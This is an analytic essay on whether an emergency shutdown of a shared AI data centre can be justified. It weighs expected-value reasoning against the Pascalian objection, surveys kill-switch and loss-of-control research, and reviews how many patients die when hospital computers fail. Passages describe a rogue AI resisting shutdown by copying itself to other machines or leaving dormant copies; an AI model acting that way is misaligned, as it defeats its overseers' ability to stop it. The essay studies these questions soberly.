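# Tiny Probabilities, Enormous Stakes and Emergency AI Shutdowns: The Pascalian Objection

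## The decision to shut down a shared AI data centre

An emergency shutdown of an AI system is an order or act that stops the system, or the facility running it, because someone believes the system is out of human control. The facility may also run the computers of banks, shops and hospitals, so shutting it down can harm people who have nothing to do with AI. The Pascalian objection concerns how that harm could be justified. It is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it prudent to believe in God. The objection applies to any argument like Pascal's for accepting a definite loss now in return for a small chance of an enormous benefit.

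In an invented case, a cloud region (a group of data centres that one provider runs in one area) hosts an AI system that its developer suspects is out of control. The region also hosts patient records, X-ray and scan archives, and ambulance dispatch for many hospitals. Narrower attempts to stop the system have failed or would take too long. The authorities can still switch off the whole region for three days, but their advisers expect 200 hospital patients to die as a result. That figure is also invented, and is included only to give the argument a definite number of deaths to weigh.

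Hospitals do depend on shared clouds in this way. On 20 October 2025 a fault struck the Northern Virginia region of Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A digital chief at one British hospital trust told Digital Health News, in *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025), that at least ten National Health Service sites had lost systems that morning and gone back to paper records. In Boston, Tufts Medicine, which keeps its whole records system on AWS, had slow computers and minor delays to laboratory results. It told Becker's Hospital Review, in *AWS outage disrupts Tufts Medicine; other health systems unaffected*, that clinical care was never compromised. Baptist Memorial Health Care in Memphis, which also keeps its records on AWS, reported no disruption.

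Design may explain some of the difference. The Uptime Institute, in *Cloud availability improved in 2025 — but worst cases worsen* (2026), notes that applications built to run across several regions can keep working when one region fails. A toll of 200 deaths would therefore require many hospitals without that protection and a much longer interruption than Amazon's, which was largely over within the day. Neither hospital report mentions a death.

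### Loss of control and expected value

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts a stricter definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which nobody controls the system and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If the developer's suspicion is correct, the invented case meets both definitions, since regaining control would kill 200 patients. If the suspicion is mistaken, there was no loss of control and the patients die needlessly.

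The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a £600 phone has a 5 per cent chance of breaking beyond repair this year. The expected loss is 0.05 × £600 + 0.95 × £0, or £30, so a £50 insurance policy costs more than it pays back on average. The £30 is an average, since an uninsured owner loses either £600 or nothing. The 200 deaths are also an expected value. For example, the advisers might think that either 100 or 300 people would die, with equal probability, which gives an expected toll of 200 although neither outcome is 200 deaths.

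That estimate also assumes the shutdown would last three days, which is optimistic. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, in which automated systems interact too fast for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against its overseers. For accidents, he recommends something like the automatic trading halts on stock exchanges, which trigger and reset quickly. Against an adversarial system, he would keep each measure in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone, and nobody can promise that this will take three days. The uncertainty matters to hospitals. The digital chief who spoke to Digital Health News said that staff can plan around an outage of known length, but that one of unknown length triggers emergency command procedures.

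### From one chip to the whole internet

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), an October white paper from Brown University, arranges the possible responses on a ladder and lists the parties who would have to carry out each one.

| Rung | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer; deployer (the firm putting the model to use) |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, or withdrawal of the system's access credentials | Developer; cloud provider |
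| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Carriers of internet traffic; internet exchanges; the operator leasing out the data centre space |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility; grid operator; government |

On rung 3, the developer can stop one model and leave a hospital's records system running on the machine beside it. On rung 4, the operator shuts down the whole building and everything running in it. Switching off a cloud region means doing this for every building in the region. Colgan and colleagues explain that cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and costliest response.

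*AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts interventions by level, from the hardware and buildings that an AI system needs up to the software and communications through which it acts. At each level, some organisation, not necessarily the AI's developer, has technical control of the switch. Each level also has both narrow and broad switches. An infrastructure intervention can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and a network intervention can block one internet address or cut the links between many. More physical measures are therefore not always broader, although arranging measures on a ladder suggests that they are. Officials should look for the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that will halt the incident.

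Some of the narrow switches must be installed before an emergency. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches and limits on the connections between chips among the controls that data centres could have. A region whose data centres had these controls might never face the choice in the hypothetical case, which assumes that no such control is available.

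Broader measures harm more bystanders because a cloud provider puts many customers in the same buildings, on the same cables and power supply, so whatever disables a building disables all of them. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged three AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and Amazon warned of a prolonged recovery, as Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, three large Emirati banks had significant outages, as did payment platforms and the ride-hailing and food-delivery service Careem. Gruetzemacher observes that if responders cannot tie a suspect system to particular machines, they may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately, which would harm more people.

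*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which analysts and current and former officials played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. In all four runs, they questioned whether a wholesale shutdown was feasible and asked for ways to switch off only the riskiest systems. They also wanted, but did not have, an estimate of how their emergency measures would affect the rest of society. These four two-hour games are fair evidence of what decision-makers would lack in such a crisis, though they cannot establish which measures would work.

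Gruetzemacher groups the measures by severity. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down computing clusters or cloud regions, so it covers the invented case. Class 2 is the widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could harm billions of people by cutting off medical care, food and water. He writes that the threat must exceed the "near certain catastrophic cost" of a Class 2 shutdown to justify it. He asks for extremely high-confidence verification before anyone orders one, but concedes in a note that such verification may not be available quickly. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the cloud region, where a shutdown is nearly certain to cause harm while the threat is only suspected.

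*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, assesses the broadest options in the literature: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (nuclear detonations in space that damage electronics on the ground), a shutdown of the global internet, and "tool AI", meaning specialised programs that would hunt a rogue system or compete with it for computing power. None of them looks reliable to Vermeer. The pulse would do massive collateral damage, might provoke nuclear retaliation and might not even work. An internet shutdown would disrupt essential services and probably remain incomplete. Tool AI would be better targeted, but it is speculative and could itself escape control. Vermeer suggests that where responders can identify the target, they might do better to cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region. That measure is moderate compared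 with the other options, though it looks drastic from a hospital ward.

Shutting down a shared data centre is also feasible. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" and a global one almost impossible. He thought local interventions could be enough for the incidents seen up to then. In the invented case, then, deciding whether to give the order is harder than the engineering.

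### The defence and the objection

According to the expected-value defence of giving the order, the shutdown is justified if it saves more than 200 lives in expectation. The expected number of lives saved is the number of people an AI catastrophe would kill multiplied by the amount by which the shutdown lowers its probability. With eight billion lives at stake, a reduction of one in 40 million is enough to reach 200.

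People who raise the Pascalian objection accept that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can give a large expected loss, but they deny that this settles whether to shut down the data centre. They argue that when the probability is tiny or poorly grounded, a large expected loss is not a good reason for a shutdown that will almost certainly cause deaths, because anyone can make the expected loss larger by imagining a worse catastrophe.

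Calling a probability tiny is a different objection from calling it poorly grounded, and either can apply without the other. In a lottery that draws six balls from 59, each ticket has about one chance in 45 million of matching them all. That probability is tiny but well grounded, since it comes from counting the possible draws. An adviser might see some odd behaviour on the night and put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, which is not tiny, but may have no sound basis for that figure.

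The objection that the probability is too small to justify the shutdown would remain even if that probability were known exactly. Suppose researchers had established beyond dispute that the shutdown lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 40 million. On average, in all but one of 40 million such shutdowns, the patients would die and no catastrophe would be averted. Someone who finds that intolerable will not change their mind on learning more about the AI system, because the disagreement is over how much weight a small chance deserves. A defender of the shutdown will reply that the one remaining shutdown would prevent eight billion deaths, and that leaving those deaths out of the calculation is hard to reconcile with respect for human life.

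Evidence could answer the complaint about poor grounding, but little exists yet. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI research at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to decide whether to trigger a shutdown, and Hall adds that they might have to decide before they had all the information. Players in the RAND exercise said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. A Pascalian objector would see this as an example of the error, because ignorance makes a drastic step more attractive. It could equally be ordinary prudence, like evacuating a building after someone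 reports a gas smell, and the exercise doesn't show which it is.

Neither complaint implies that an AI catastrophe is improbable. Someone who thinks one is quite likely within a decade can still object that this shutdown would barely change the odds, because the suspected system may be harmless or the order may come too late. Some defences of a shutdown also don't need enormous stakes. Colgan and colleagues expect that authorities would most want a power cut in a mid-level emergency, with a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can locate. If such a system threatened 10,000 lives, the shutdown would have to lower the risk by two percentage points just to offset 200 deaths. Two percentage points is not a tiny probability, and an objector could only question the evidence for it.

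## The expected-value calculation and its break-even probability

The defence of the shutdown fits into one line of algebra. Let D be the number of deaths the shutdown causes, and S the number of lives an AI catastrophe would take. Let q be the difference-making probability, which is the probability of catastrophe without the shutdown minus the probability of catastrophe with it. The authorities should shut the region down if

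q × S > D

Dividing both sides by S gives the break-even probability, D ÷ S. If q equals this value, the expected lives saved equal the expected deaths caused. If q is higher, the defence favours the shutdown. If D is 200 and S is the 8 billion people now alive, the break-even probability is the one in 40 million already mentioned.

The formula treats a death that the authorities cause as no worse than one they fail to prevent, which many people would dispute. It also takes the 200 deaths as given, although estimating them requires evidence about what happens to patients when hospital computers fail. Most of the difficulty, however, is in estimating q. Without the shutdown, the authorities would still try milder steps, such as cutting the region's outside connections while its machines keep running, so q is the improvement that the shutdown offers over the best of those steps.

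### What q is made of

A shutdown averts a catastrophe only if several things are true together. The system must really be out of control, it must be going to cause a catastrophe unless someone stops it, and the shutdown must stop it where the milder step would have failed. The shutdown might also bring about a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, and that chance counts against it. In symbols,

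q = (a × c × s) − h

| Symbol | What it is the probability of |
|---|---|
| a | The alarm is true |
| c | The system, if out of control, causes a catastrophe unless someone stops it |
| s | The shutdown then stops it, and the milder step would not have |
| h | The shutdown itself brings about a catastrophe |

Multiplying a, c and s is valid because c assumes that the alarm is true and s assumes that a catastrophe is on its way. The three need not be independent, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes of its own, similar calculations. For example, if the evidence for the alarm is that the system has been copying itself to other companies' machines, c is higher because such a system is more dangerous, and s is lower because switching off one region leaves the copies running.

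Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, used the same kind of multiplication in a well-known estimate of the risk from AI. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that he took a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives, which gives a 10 per cent risk overall. (An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or in some other way.) Ord's figure covers every AI system for a century, whereas q covers a single shutdown order about one system.

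*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* scores various routes to disaster but doesn't derive a probability from the scores, since that would require an explicit probabilistic model and supporting evidence. Anyone who offers a probability should state the event, the setting in which the AI operates, the period covered and the evidence. The period matters a good deal for a shutdown because three days without power may lower the risk for that week but not for the year, if the developer then restarts the same system.

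Estimating *a* requires investigation. In the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues describe, one of the players' key needs was to establish who was behind the cyberattack. If human hackers had been responsible, *a* would have been zero, however bad the attack, and shutting down an AI system would have achieved nothing.

The value of s is easy to misjudge because it is large only if an AI system could survive a milder step but not the loss of its data centres. If people can easily stop a malfunctioning system, a milder step will usually be enough and s is small. The leading arguments for existential risk from AI rely on the premise that people could not easily do this. Thorstad (2026) examines that premise in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* and concludes that the existing arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence to establish what their proponents claim. If nobody can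 stop the system at all, s is also small, because the shutdown would fail too. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start up again once the authorities relax their measures. People usually offer the warning that a rogue AI would be unstoppable as a reason for drastic action, but it is a reason against shutting down the data centres.

Gruetzemacher thinks that the loss of digital infrastructure could set off a catastrophe in supply chains. Losing one cloud region for three days is far less severe, so h is presumably tiny. But a × c × s may be tiny too, and if h equals that product, it cancels the whole benefit.

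### Why a high risk of catastrophe is not enough

A common answer to the Pascalian objection is that the risk from AI is not small. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this answer fails. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. In a Pascal's mugging, someone gets another person to comply by claiming stakes so large that they outweigh the tiny probability that the claim is true.

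Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a "bajillion" that he is telling the truth, and he reminds you that the fate of ten bajillion people depends on the coin. When you protest that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50 per cent. He is right about that probability, but it gives you no reason to hand over the wallet. The example also works without the theology if you replace the coin with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth.

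The baseline risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe if nobody acts, is high in this story. It is a mugging because q, the chance that paying changes the outcome, is minute. The argument is sound, and it also applies to the cloud region, where a shutdown may barely change the odds of even a likely catastrophe. The baseline still matters because a shutdown cannot remove more risk than exists. With 8 billion lives at stake, the shutdown would fail the test if the baseline were below one in 40 million, though a baseline of 10 per cent would show only that it might pass.

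Thornley was writing about individuals deciding whether to work on AI safety, and he thinks their chances of making a difference are high enough. Commenters on the post replied that the dispute is more often about what a government should do, and that a government facing a high risk can probably reduce it substantially. Their reply is fair for a programme of laws and inspections lasting years. It applies less clearly to an order to switch off one region, which has a government's authority behind it but is only one act against one suspect.

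Another commenter argued that tiny chances can also add up. If a vast number of people each hand over a wallet, and the payments together are certain to save everyone, it would be absurd for each of them to refuse because one wallet achieves so little. The totals are less favourable for shutdowns. At break-even, the 40 million shutdowns needed on average to avert one catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, as many as the catastrophe itself. Above break-even, the shutdowns would save more people than they kill on average, but no government will face the millions of alarms needed for actual results to approach that average.

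The stranger in the alley either helps or does nothing, whereas people who try to prevent an AI catastrophe may accidentally cause one, and they disagree about which efforts are harmful. If that risk, h, exceeds a × c × s, then q is negative, the shutdown adds to the overall risk, and a larger S strengthens the case against it. A defender who multiplies by an enormous S therefore has to be sure that q is positive, which is hard when q is very small and the possible harms of a shutdown are as speculative as its benefits.

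### The sum for the invented case

Suppose the advisers put the chance that the alarm is true at 1 per cent, the chance that such a system would go on to cause a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, and the chance that the shutdown alone would stop it at 5 per cent. These inputs are invented, like the 200 deaths, and whether anyone could estimate them responsibly is a separate question. Leaving h aside,

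q = 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005

or five in 10 million. Multiplied by 8 billion lives, this gives 4,000 expected lives saved, which is twenty times the number of deaths.

These advisers are 99 per cent sure that the alarm is false. They are 99.9 per cent sure that no catastrophe would follow even if it were true, and 95 per cent sure that, if a catastrophe were coming, the shutdown would be useless or unnecessary. According to the formula, they should still order the shutdown. Some people find this argument irresistible, while others assume there must be an error in it.

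The margin of twenty is also less secure than it looks. If the advisers had overstated each of the three inputs threefold, they would have overstated q by a factor of 27, and the true expected saving would be 148 lives, fewer than would be lost to the shutdown. An h just below five in 10 million would also reverse the result.

With other inputs, the decision would no longer be Pascalian. If engineers had watched the system disable its own monitoring and lock out its operators, the advisers might choose inputs of 50, 10 and 20 per cent. Then q would be 1 per cent and the expected saving would be 80 million lives, so an objector could dispute only the evidence for those inputs.

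The break-even probability also rises and falls with D. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare supplies of food, medicine and power to keep the harm from an emergency shutdown manageable. If preparation cut the expected deaths from 200 to two, the break-even probability would fall to one in 4 billion. Most people would then find the order easier to defend, even though a much smaller probability could justify it. A low break-even probability therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning is Pascalian, since it can result from modest harm as well as from enormous stakes.

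### Counting people not yet born

So far S has included only people now alive. A catastrophe that left no survivors would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, and some philosophers count those lives too. Two estimates of their number that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2013 recur in this debate. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out the conservative one. It assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, quotes the larger estimate, that a future civilisation descended from ours might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives.

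| Whose lives count | S | Break-even when D is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now alive | 8 billion | 1 in 40 million |
| Bostrom's conservative estimate of future lives | 10¹⁶ | 2 in 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom's larger estimate of future lives | 10⁵² | 2 in 10⁵⁰ |

Two in 10¹⁴ is one in 50 trillion. Two in 10⁵⁰ is less likely than winning a 45-million-to-one lottery six times in a row with one ticket each time. Even if the figure of 10⁵² has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, as Bostrom was willing to suppose, the break-even probability rises only to two in 10⁴⁸. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (Multiplying his figures gives a number ten billion times larger.) Tarsney observes that people who followed such reasoning would give up enormous present benefits for a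 chance of around one in 10³⁰. He thinks taking that chance is rationally permissible but not required.

The figure of 10¹⁶ greatly overstates what one shutdown could save, because humanity would still have to survive later catastrophes. On Thorstad's model, extinction risk would have to fall below two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting the full billion years. Ord puts existential risk this century at about one in six, and stopping one rogue system would not bring the risk close to two in a million per century.

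Thorstad's approach suggests a more realistic S. If every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, humanity can expect to complete (1 − r) ÷ r more centuries. That is four centuries if r is 20 per cent and 99 if r is 1 per cent. With a population of 10 billion and lives of a hundred years, the 20 per cent risk gives an S of 40 billion future lives and a break-even probability of about one in 200 million. The 1 per cent risk gives 990 billion lives and about one in 5 billion. Thorstad applies the same correction to a much-cited study of spending against biological threats. One of the study's models gives a cost of between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Assuming a 20 per cent risk per century from all sources raises the cost to between $50 and $200.

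*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions whether anyone should assume that later centuries will be so dangerous. It quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years. Someone who thought the chance was 10 per cent would put S at 10¹⁵ and break-even at two in 10¹³. The reply concludes that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, need not appeal to tiny probabilities. That may be true of the probability that the future is long. But a Pascalian objector doubts q, and a long future lowers the value q has to reach without raising q itself.

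In the worked example, q is five in 10 million, and the shutdown passes the test even if only living people are counted. Adding future lives would change the result only if q were below one in 40 million, where the objection is strongest. With future lives included and S set at 10¹⁶, the same q gives an expected saving of 5 billion lives, so a shutdown that killed 4 billion people would also pass.

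Thornley, writing with Shulman, calls this kind of result overshooting. They argue that a democratic government cannot base its policy on future lives, because it would have to impose extreme costs on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, which they value at $646 billion on conservative assumptions. About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

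To make the 0.1 points plausible, they ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that match ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is a difference-making probability, and it is 40,000 times the break-even probability for the cloud region. But they are judging a whole programme, so their estimate doesn't support any particular figure for a single emergency order.

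### Comparison with one-in-a-million risks

Regulators already deal with very small probabilities of death. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses a one in a million chance of death per year as a guideline, below which people generally regard a risk as insignificant, according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. In the late 1990s the average annual risk of dying from using gas in Great Britain was lower than that, at about one in 1.5 million, yet HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks. For major hazard sites such as chemical plants, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* allows operators with risks this low to rely on established good practice if they show it is up to date and relevant.

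These are baseline risks to one person, so they do not correspond neatly to q. If everyone would die in the catastrophe, a shutdown with a q of one in 40 million lowers each living person's risk of death by one in 40 million, which any individual could reasonably ignore. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. A crude extension of that criterion, which holds deaths multiplied by frequency constant, would make an event that killed 8 billion people intolerable above one in 800 billion a year. HSE did not intend this extension, and it presupposes the multiplication that a Pascalian objector rejects. Still, HSE's use of a separate criterion suggests that judging a mass disaster by each person's share of the risk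 misses something.

Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, also sets the threshold at one in a million. He argues that worries about Pascal's mugging are out of place at or above that level, while one in 10 billion seems "reasonably pascalian" to him. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash from engine failure, but pilots still train for engine failure. A single training session has only a minute chance of preventing a crash, yet nobody considers the training a case of Pascal's mugging. Lewis also cites the search for asteroids that could destroy civilisation, although the chance of such an impact is only between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. The chance that a given telescope prevents one must be smaller still.

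The worked example's q of five in 10 million is just below the one-in-a-million line on Lewis's scale. Counting only living people, the break-even probability is one in 40 million, which is still 250 times more likely than one in 10 billion and therefore near risks that societies already manage. Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives lowers it to one in 50 trillion, well into the Pascalian range, and counting 10⁵² makes it too small to compare with anything in practical life. If Thorstad's later risks shorten the future, break-even falls between the figures for living people and for 10¹⁶ future lives, at the lowest about one in 5 billion.

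The odds in voting are an even closer match. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used polls to estimate that an average American voter had a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado the chance was about one in 10 million. Much as one would to find q, they multiplied the probability that a state's electoral votes would be necessary for victory by the probability that the state would be tied if so. The shutdown's break-even probability lies between the two figures. But a needless shutdown kills 200 people, whereas a wasted vote takes an hour or so. None of Lewis's examples involves killing anyone either. They are good evidence that a probability of this size can be worth acting on, but they don't show what one may do to other people because of it.

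Lewis concedes that his threshold depends on how one divides up the risk. Crossing a road once without looking is only slightly dangerous, but doing it for a lifetime is reckless. In the same way, the authorities could treat the shutdown as one of twenty they expect to order on similar evidence. The combined chance of averting a catastrophe would then be one in 100,000, well above the threshold, and the deaths would rise to 4,000. Grouping decisions can make a probability look less Pascalian, but it doesn't change the ratio of lives saved to lives lost.

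*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* starts from the baseline risk instead. When the post's author asked people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction was within a decade, they gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. The author's own guess is perhaps 1 per cent, roughly the share of people in the United States who are in prison or jail. Nobody considers that share unimaginably small, and preparing for a danger that likely is foresight. This is a good argument against someone who dismisses AI catastrophe as a one-in-a-sextillion fantasy, so long as the estimates deserve some trust. It is little help in judging a particular shutdown, for the reason Thornley gives. A reader of the post who works in AI safety also noted that a typical person's influence on the risk may be vanishingly small even if the risk is not.

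The baseline can still help to estimate c if we also know how often AI systems escape control. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent over a decade, and that any catastrophe would begin with a real loss of control. If there were a hundred such incidents in that time, each would have on average about a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming the catastrophe, which is the value of c in the worked example. If there were only ten, the average would be about 1 per cent, and the shutdown would be expected to save 40,000 lives instead of 4,000.

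## How many people die when hospital computer systems fail

The calculation so far has assumed that the shutdown causes 200 deaths (D = 200). The Pascalian objection also treats those deaths as certain, while the catastrophe is only possible. Evidence from hospitals whose computer systems have failed bears on both assumptions. Most of it comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation out of its systems and demand payment.

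*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries. It could not combine the results into a single death rate, because some studies measured survival after cardiac arrest, some counted cancelled appointments, and 40 of the 59 were qualitative. The review is more informative about how outages hurt people. Delays of minutes or hours harm stroke and trauma patients. Cancer patients miss radiotherapy, or their doctors have to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Staff can't look up allergies or old scans, and when phones and pagers fail too, they can't call a colleague in an emergency.

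### Deaths during American ransomware attacks

The best estimate of deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay. An earlier draft by the same three researchers describes the method. They identified 74 attacks that hit 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021, and linked them to records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65.

Hospitals under attack turn some patients away, which would distort a simple comparison of death rates before and during an attack. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, and compared them with patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and left before the attack. Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so death rates would differ between the two groups even without an attack. To account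 for this, the researchers measured the same difference at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked, excluding those close enough to receive diverted patients. As a check, they repeated the analysis using hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised the death rate among these patients by 1.27 percentage points with the first comparison group and 1.40 with the second. About 37 of every 1,000 such patients would ordinarily die in hospital, and an attack added 13 or 14 deaths, a relative increase of between 34 and 38 per cent. The standard errors imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points for the first estimate. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowered both estimates only slightly but made them less precise.

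The size of the effect is uncertain. In the earlier draft, the first comparison gave an increase of only 0.77 points, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so the estimate depends a good deal on how the researchers analyse much the same records. The draft also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. If attacks killed people who would otherwise have lived for years, that measure should rise too. It may be too noisy to show the effect. But some of the extra patients who died in hospital may already have been close to death, and the outage may have brought their deaths forward by days or weeks, or kept them in hospital when they would have died at home.

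McGlave and colleagues looked separately at 31 more severe attacks, which had led hospitals to divert ambulances or delay scheduled care, and found that the increase in deaths was about 1.6 times the average increase across all attacks. Patients who arrived during the first week of an attack were also around half a percentage point more likely to die, but this figure is harder to interpret because hospitals could choose whom to admit by then.

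Straw and colleagues report that Neprash's team calculated a total of 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month.

### Neighbouring hospitals

Hospitals hit by a cyberattack send patients elsewhere, which can harm people at hospitals whose own computers still work. On 1 May 2021 ransomware disabled computers at an organisation that ran four hospitals in San Diego County and handled a quarter of the county's inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two nearby emergency departments during the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks of disruption and the four weeks afterwards.

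Ambulance arrivals rose by 35 per cent during the attack, and the number of patients who left before a clinician saw them rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. Yet the typical time from a stroke patient's arrival to a brain scan barely changed, going from 19 minutes to 18. The staff seem to have protected their most urgent patients while others waited longer. Dameff and colleagues did not measure deaths, and without a comparison area they could not rule out other causes for the increases.

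*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) examined cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals over the same twelve weeks. Among people whose hearts stopped before they reached hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent, then recovered to about 41 per cent.

Those percentages are based on very few patients: four out of ten before the attack, one out of 22 during it and five out of 12 afterwards. The fall is statistically significant, but the patients may have differed between periods. Heart rhythms that a defibrillator can correct offer the best chance of survival, and across all the cardiac arrests in the study they were less common during the attack (21 per cent of cases) than before it (33 per cent) or after it (47 per cent). Pham and colleagues also lacked full records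 of ambulance journey times and of whether bystanders had attempted resuscitation.

The result is also less directly about deaths than it sounds. Survival, regardless of brain damage, did not differ significantly between the three periods. Four of the 22 patients during the attack left hospital alive, but three of them had serious brain damage. D counts only deaths, so it leaves out such harm.

Larger studies confirm that patients move to neighbouring hospitals, where the computers still work, but have not found more deaths there. Abouk and Powell (2024), in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, studied attacks across California. Emergency visits fell by 16 per cent at the targeted hospitals in the second week and rose by 7 per cent at nearby ones in the third, according to HealthDay's *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted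 by Ransomware*. Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths among patients already in neighbouring hospitals, though they could not rule out a rise of about 0.4 percentage points.

### WannaCry and CrowdStrike

Two shorter failures hit many hospitals at once, as a cloud shutdown would. The WannaCry ransomware spread through the National Health Service (NHS) in England on Friday 12 May 2017. It infected 34 of the trusts that run NHS hospitals and disrupted another 46. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening, but the disruption continued through the following week. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared that week with the rest of April to June, and infected trusts with uninfected ones.

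Infected trusts admitted 6 per cent fewer patients and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. English emergency departments recorded 310 deaths that week, against 360 the week before and 303 the week after, and infected trusts did no worse than the others. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because the confidence interval extended to 0.1 extra deaths per trust per day, or about 24 deaths across 34 trusts over seven days. The analysis also counted only deaths in emergency departments, so it would have missed deaths on wards, where the American study found its effect. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm.

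A later analysis, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* (Zhang, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2023), by contrast found higher mortality at trusts that WannaCry had affected. It studied whether hospitals did better when they could see family doctors' records, and included WannaCry as one of many other factors. Its annual index compares deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge with the number expected. In 2017 the index was 7.3 points higher at the affected trusts (confidence interval 3.4 to 11.1).

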